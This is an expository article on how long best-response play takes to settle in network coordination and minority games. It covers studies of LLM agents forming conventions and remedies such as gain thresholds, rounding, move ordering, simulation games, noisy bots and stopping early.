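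For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when everyone could meet everyone and slowest on random networks with four neighbours per agent. In the most extreme case, with QwQ-32B, agreement took 12 times as long on the sparse network. The difference shrank quickly as agents gained neighbours. With 16 neighbours per agent, no word pair took QwQ-32B more than 1.8 times as long as when everyone could meet everyone. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, followed no consistent order. One of its word pairs never led to agreement when everyone could meet everyone but always did on the sparse random networks.

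Dhayalkar expressed each agent's belief in a statement as a probability and measured the average at the end. The agents used eight models with at most 9 billion parameters each. Dhayalkar recorded how they revised their beliefs in 73,080 controlled exchanges and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. The number of links and how well they connected the network explained practically none of the variation in the final average. In real groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false statements by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

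One paper is therefore about how long a discrete choice takes, and the other is about where a continuous belief ends up. Where they overlap, they mostly agree. Passaro and colleagues found that in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The other two combinations show that the network can occasionally change the outcome as well, so Dhayalkar's title is too general.

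Dhayalkar's result also does not show that connectivity has no effect on speed. In the classical theory, agents average their neighbours' opinions, and connectivity determines how quickly they agree. If the averaging preserves the group's mean, the network has no effect on the final opinion in that theory either. The way the models revised their beliefs is stronger evidence against the theory. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of revised beliefs lay outside the range between the agent's own belief and its partner's, and between 5% and 24% of revisions moved away from a partner who clearly disagreed. The agents had no payoffs, so the study does not show whether they would best-respond in a game.

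Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents, who always say the other word, are needed to overturn an established convention. For Phi-4, overturning the word that the population preferred took 29% of the agents when everyone could meet everyone, but only 13% on the sparse random network. This fits the theory that dense networks can settle quickly and then resist change. For Llama, however, the sparse network required a larger share of committed agents than the fully connected one.

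### What a few dozen participants cannot show

Only the simulations by Passaro and colleagues cover a wide enough range of population sizes to show much about how settling time grows. For the Llama word pair that needed a sparse network, increasing the population from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the median time only from 64 to 79 rounds on the random network with four neighbours per agent. This is far from exponential growth, but that network was not designed to make settling slow.

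A laboratory experiment could hardly detect exponential growth, even on a network designed to produce it. Michel and Scott's construction with four levels has 36 agents, the same number as Judd and colleagues' experiment. Perfect best responders would make 482 moves on it, fewer than n², which is 1,296. Testing smaller versions as well would not help much. With 12, 20, 28 and 36 agents, the runs take 14, 50, 158 and 482 moves, while a cubic curve that starts at the same point gives 14, 65, 178 and 378. Differences between groups of people could easily be larger than the gaps between these two sets of numbers.

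The participants would also have to respond to tiny differences in payoff. If the lightest edge in the 36-agent network were worth one cent, the heaviest would be worth $655.36, and some players would have to choose correctly when only a cent or two was at stake. A single careless switch could end the long run early or change the moves that follow.

A time limit would hide the most informative result. At one move a second, a three-minute limit would stop the 36-person game after 180 moves. The experimenters would learn only that the group needed more than 180 moves to settle, which both the exponential formula and the cubic curve predict.

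## Shortening convergence, or stopping before it

The exponentially long runs occur only when agents respond to relatively small gains in games whose payoffs cover a huge range. A designer who controls the agents' software, or the platform they use, can change either condition, the order of moves, the game itself or some of the agents. Each remedy has drawbacks, and sometimes it is better to stop before play settles.

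### Ignoring small gains

Suppose agents switch only if they gain at least ε. The range-over-gain bound then limits the number of switches to the range of the potential divided by ε, whatever the weights. Play stops once no agent can gain ε or more by switching alone.

On the path of 100 agents with weights 1 to 99, the left-to-right order takes 4,950 moves, each with a gain of 1. If agents switch only when they gain at least 2, agent 1 stays. Agent 2 disagrees with both neighbours, so it switches and gains 3. Agent 3 now agrees with agent 2 and would gain only 1 by copying agent 4, so it stays too. This pattern continues, and everyone plays 1 after a single round of 50 moves.

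The result here happens to be exactly stable, but a fixed minimum can also shut out weakly connected agents. An agent whose edge weights add up to less than ε never moves, even when all its neighbours give it reason to.

A relative minimum treats strong and weak ties alike. Suppose agents in a minority game move only if this multiplies their payoff by more than ρ, and let U be the total weight of an agent's edges. Its payoffs before and after a switch add up to U, so it moves only if it currently earns less than U/(ρ + 1). As Caragiannis and Jiang (2022), in *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming*, point out, each move then raises the potential by more than U(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). The potential cannot exceed n · U_max/2, so the number of moves is less than

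(n/2) × (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1) × U_max/U_min.

For 100 agents with equal totals and ρ = 1.1, the bound is 1,050 moves. If the totals differ by a factor of up to 1,000, it rises to about a million.

Play stops at a ρ-approximate equilibrium, in which every agent earns at least U/(ρ + 1). For ρ = 1.1 that is 48% of U, close to the 50% that a stable profile guarantees. For ρ = 3 it is 25%, half of what an agent can expect from tossing a coin, so an equilibrium this loose does little more than protect individual agents from very bad outcomes.

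If each move must raise the agent's payoff by at least 5%, the run on Michel and Scott's 84-agent network ends after 22 moves instead of 354,290. The first two agents of each level and the base pair still move, because each gains more than 6%. Agent 3 of level 1 would be next, but moving would raise its payoff only from 40 to 41, or 2.5%. No other agent can gain at all, so play stops. These percentages assume that a negative edge pays its weight when its two agents match.

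Other networks are slow even when a threshold makes agents ignore small relative gains. Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2010) gave an example in *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfying Games*. According to Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin (2014), in *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria in constraint satisfaction*, it takes exponentially long to settle for any ρ below 1.05, whatever order the agents move in. The same is true of Papp and Wattenhofer's weighted networks for every threshold short of unanimity. By the bound above, the agents' total weights must differ enormously in such examples.

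When all weights are equal, a random start makes a threshold more effective. *Stabilization Bounds for Influence Propagation from a Random Initial State* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2021) gives the example of a wireless provider that cannot control which devices are near each other or when they switch, but can start each one on a random frequency. Networks that settle slowly rely on well-connected agents, and after a random start these agents conflict with only about half their neighbours.

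| Share of conflicts needed to switch | Longest run from a random start |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% | Order n² |
| Below 67% | More than linear on some networks, at least n^(1+c) for some c > 0 |
| Above 75% | O(n log n) |

These bounds hold with high probability, even if an adversary chooses the order of moves. A random start therefore does not help much unless agents are also reluctant to switch.

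### Choosing who moves

In a two-action coordination game, a designer can guarantee a short run without knowing the payoffs. The designer first allows only switches from 0 to 1, until nobody wants to make one, and then only switches from 1 to 0. Each of the n agents switches at most once per phase, so play takes at most 2n moves. The result is stable because agents only leave action 1 during the second phase, which never gives an agent playing 0 a reason to switch to 1. This works for any positive weights and with private preferences, so it avoids the exponentially long runs in opinion games.

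The disadvantage is that the designer influences the outcome. On the equal-weight path that starts at 10101, everyone ends up on 1 if switches to 1 come first, and on 0 if switches to 0 come first.

Feldman, Snappir and Tamir, in *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, study how rules for picking the next mover affect the quality of the outcome. In one of their games, n players travel between the same two places and share the cost of each link with its other users. The first player to move determines the route that all later movers choose. Picking the player whose new route has the lowest total cost leads to the best outcome that play can reach. Picking the player who currently pays most can lead to an outcome n times as expensive. Yet this second rule reduces settling time to O(n) in two other kinds of game that they cite, so a rule that settles play quickly in some games can lead to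 a poor outcome in others.

In minority games, the two-phase method fails because an agent who leaves action 1 gives its neighbours a reason to adopt that action. When only one agent can move at each step, there is no choice of order that could shorten play. Papp and Wattenhofer's equal-weight examples take almost n² moves even in the best order.

Having agents move in a good order can still lead quickly to an approximate equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues sort agents into blocks by total weight, so that the totals within a block do not differ too much. In each phase, the agents in two consecutive blocks move, starting with the heaviest blocks.

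1. Agents in the heavier block move only if this roughly triples their payoff or better. Agents in the lighter block move for even a small relative gain.
2. When nobody in either block wants to move, the heavier block's actions become final.
3. The lighter block becomes the heavier one in the next phase. Its agents have already used up most of their possible gains, so they make few further moves and hardly disturb the agents whose actions are final.

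From any starting state, the process takes polynomially many moves and ends in a state where no agent can multiply their payoff by much more than 3. Every move benefits the agent who makes it.

This is compatible with Papp and Wattenhofer's result that some networks take exponentially long to settle, whatever order agents move in, when agents move only if it multiplies their payoff by more than 3. Unlike a uniform threshold, the block method also lets light agents move for small gains. Ignoring small gains can therefore remove moves that would end play early.

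Caragiannis and Jiang lowered the factor to 2.7371 by having a central computer find groups of light agents that raise the potential when they switch together. This increases each agent's guaranteed share of its total weight only from 25% to 27%. Both methods require a planner who knows the weights and can stop agents from moving again.

### Rounding the payoffs

A designer can also shorten play by rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of some unit g. As with whole-number weights, the number of moves is then at most the sum of all weights divided by g.

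Rounding changes each weight by at most g/2, so in a profile that is stable after rounding, an agent with d neighbours can gain at most dg/2 in the original game by switching. Suppose 100 agents have four neighbours each, and weights are at most 10 with three decimal places. Rounding to whole numbers lowers the bound from 2,000,000 moves to 2,000, and once the rounded game settles, no agent can gain more than 2 in the original game by switching.

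Rounding, like a fixed minimum gain, affects the weakest ties most, because any weight below g/2 becomes zero. If the weights in Michel and Scott's 84-agent network are rounded to multiples of 1% of the largest weight, play lasts at most about 350 moves. But 58 agents then have only zero-weight edges, so they never have a reason to move.

Rounding each weight to two significant digits would not help, because the weights would still range from 1 to 17 billion. The designer also has to reduce the number of scales. This is easy in software, but people may keep responding to the differences that the rounding hides.

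### Redesigning the game

Hirvonen and colleagues show how to build simulation games, whose payoffs reward agents for carrying out a fast algorithm. The original game must have a stable profile that a LOCAL algorithm can find in O(log* n) rounds. Any such algorithm can work in two stages. The agents first choose labels that differ from those of all other agents nearby. Each agent then works out its action from the labels within t steps of it in the network, where t does not depend on the network's size.

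The simulation game has the following rules.

- Everyone starts with an empty action, which pays nothing.
- Every other action consists of labels for all agents within t steps, together with the action that the algorithm would choose in the original game given those labels.
- An agent earns 1 if its labels match the ones that others have already chosen and no two agents within 2t + 2 steps of each other share a label. Otherwise it earns 0.

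There are enough labels for each agent to find an action that earns 1 on its turn. After one round everyone earns 1, so nobody has a reason to change, and the actions the algorithm chose form a stable profile of the original game.

Agents that best-respond while colouring a wrap-around grid with four colours can get stuck with some neighbours still sharing a colour. In a simulation game, they reach a proper colouring in one round.

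The main drawback is the amount of information involved. If everyone has three neighbours and t is only 1, the game needs 82 labels, and an agent's payoff can depend on up to 189 others, who may be six steps away. Someone also has to fund the payments, which Hirvonen and colleagues do not try to minimise. The agents must also not care about the outcome itself, or they might choose labels that steer the algorithm towards a profile they prefer.

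The method cannot work for games whose stable profiles are hard to find locally. If each agent could construct its part of a faster game from the part of the network within a fixed number of steps, a LOCAL algorithm could construct the whole game in that many rounds, simulate best response on it and translate the result back. The algorithm would then find a stable profile of the original game in fewer rounds than the lower bound allows.

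In the minority game, for example, the lower bound of order log n rounds rules out a local redesign that settles in one round, but not one that takes a few dozen rounds for a million agents. The bound does not restrict a central designer who knows the whole network and can compute a stable profile and pay everyone to play it.

### Adding a few noisy agents

Groups of people often settle too early on a stable profile that misses their goal. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether a few bots that sometimes act at random could prevent this. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game on networks of 20 nodes. Participants had five minutes to choose from three colours so that no two neighbours shared a colour, and earned more the sooner they succeeded.

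In most sessions, bots took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot either chose a colour that minimised its conflicts or, with probability 0%, 10% or 30%, picked one at random. The researchers placed the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or at random. They ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of probability and placement, and 30 with people only.

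| | People only | With three central bots at 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions solved | 20 of 30 | 17 of 20 |
| Median time, counting unsolved sessions as 300 s | 232.4 s | 103.1 s |

None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from groups without bots. Central bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts, but the conflicts that no single player could resolve lasted longer. With 30% noise, those conflicts were shorter, but there were more conflicts overall. Only 10% noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the length of those that no single player could resolve. It also changed how people played, including those with no direct link to a bot.

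The evidence for this one combination is moderate. The result (p = 0.015) would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, although a joint test did find differences among the conditions (p = 0.024). In a further experiment, 340 people who knew they were playing with bots took about as long as those who did not.

Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) followed this up with simulations in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, so they did not test whether the result with people replicates. On networks that need only two colours, a little randomness helped 50 agents with an average of two neighbours each. It hindered agents with an average of 20 neighbours, who could usually find a solution without it. For 500 agents with an average of two neighbours, no level of randomness worked well when agents could make random choices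 at any time. The right amount of randomness therefore depends on the network, and a designer would have to find it by testing.

Noisy bots help a group reach a goal sooner, but they don't shorten the time to a stable profile. A group already in an acceptable stable profile is better off without them.

### Stopping before play settles

If the designer cares about total payoff, agents may not need to reach a stable profile. The usual measure of how much selfish play costs, the price of anarchy, compares the best profile with the worst stable one. Hirvonen and colleagues argue that this is unfair when agents have little time, because they may be unable to reach either profile. They propose a measure called the inefficiency of best responses after T rounds:

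(best expected total payoff of any T-round LOCAL algorithm) / (expected total payoff after T rounds of best response).

Both start from a random profile. A ratio near 1 means that no local method could do much better in the same time.

In the equal-weight minority game, the total payoff is twice the number of edges whose ends differ. At a random start, half of all edges have differing ends on average, and every move increases that number by at least one, so the expected share never falls below half. In a stable profile, each agent differs from at least half its neighbours, which again guarantees only a share of half. Waiting for play to settle can therefore raise the total payoff, but not the guaranteed minimum.

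Some networks have a profile that cuts every edge, but local methods cannot find it quickly. Hirvonen and colleagues proved this by comparing two networks in which every agent has d neighbours. One has a perfect cut and the other does not, but they look the same from every node up to a distance of order log n. A method that uses fewer rounds must perform equally well on both, so on average it cuts at most a share

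1/2 + 1/√(d − 1)

of the edges. With 26 neighbours per agent, this is 70%, so the inefficiency of best response is at most 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. With 101 neighbours, the formula gives 60% and a ratio of 1.2. With five or fewer, it gives 100% or more and so implies no limit.

The ratio depends on how one counts payoffs. Hirvonen and colleagues add 1 to each agent's payoff and subtract the number of its matching neighbours. This raises the bound for 26 neighbours from 1.4 to 11.4, even though the agents cut the same edges. The share of edges cut is easier to interpret.

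Stopping early also loses little of the total payoff on Michel and Scott's 84-agent network. The payoff starts at about 85% of its final value and reaches almost 90% after the 22 moves that a 5% threshold allows, so the other 354,268 moves add only the last 10% or so.

But a high total can hide large differences between agents. On the path of 100 agents with weights 1 to 99, the total payoff reaches 64% of its maximum after 40 left-to-right rounds, although 59 agents still match none of their neighbours and earn nothing. If the agents are choosing a technical standard, stopping then would leave most of them unable to work with anyone. Continuing would take another 59 rounds and 1,770 switches, and the total payoff does not include the cost of switching.
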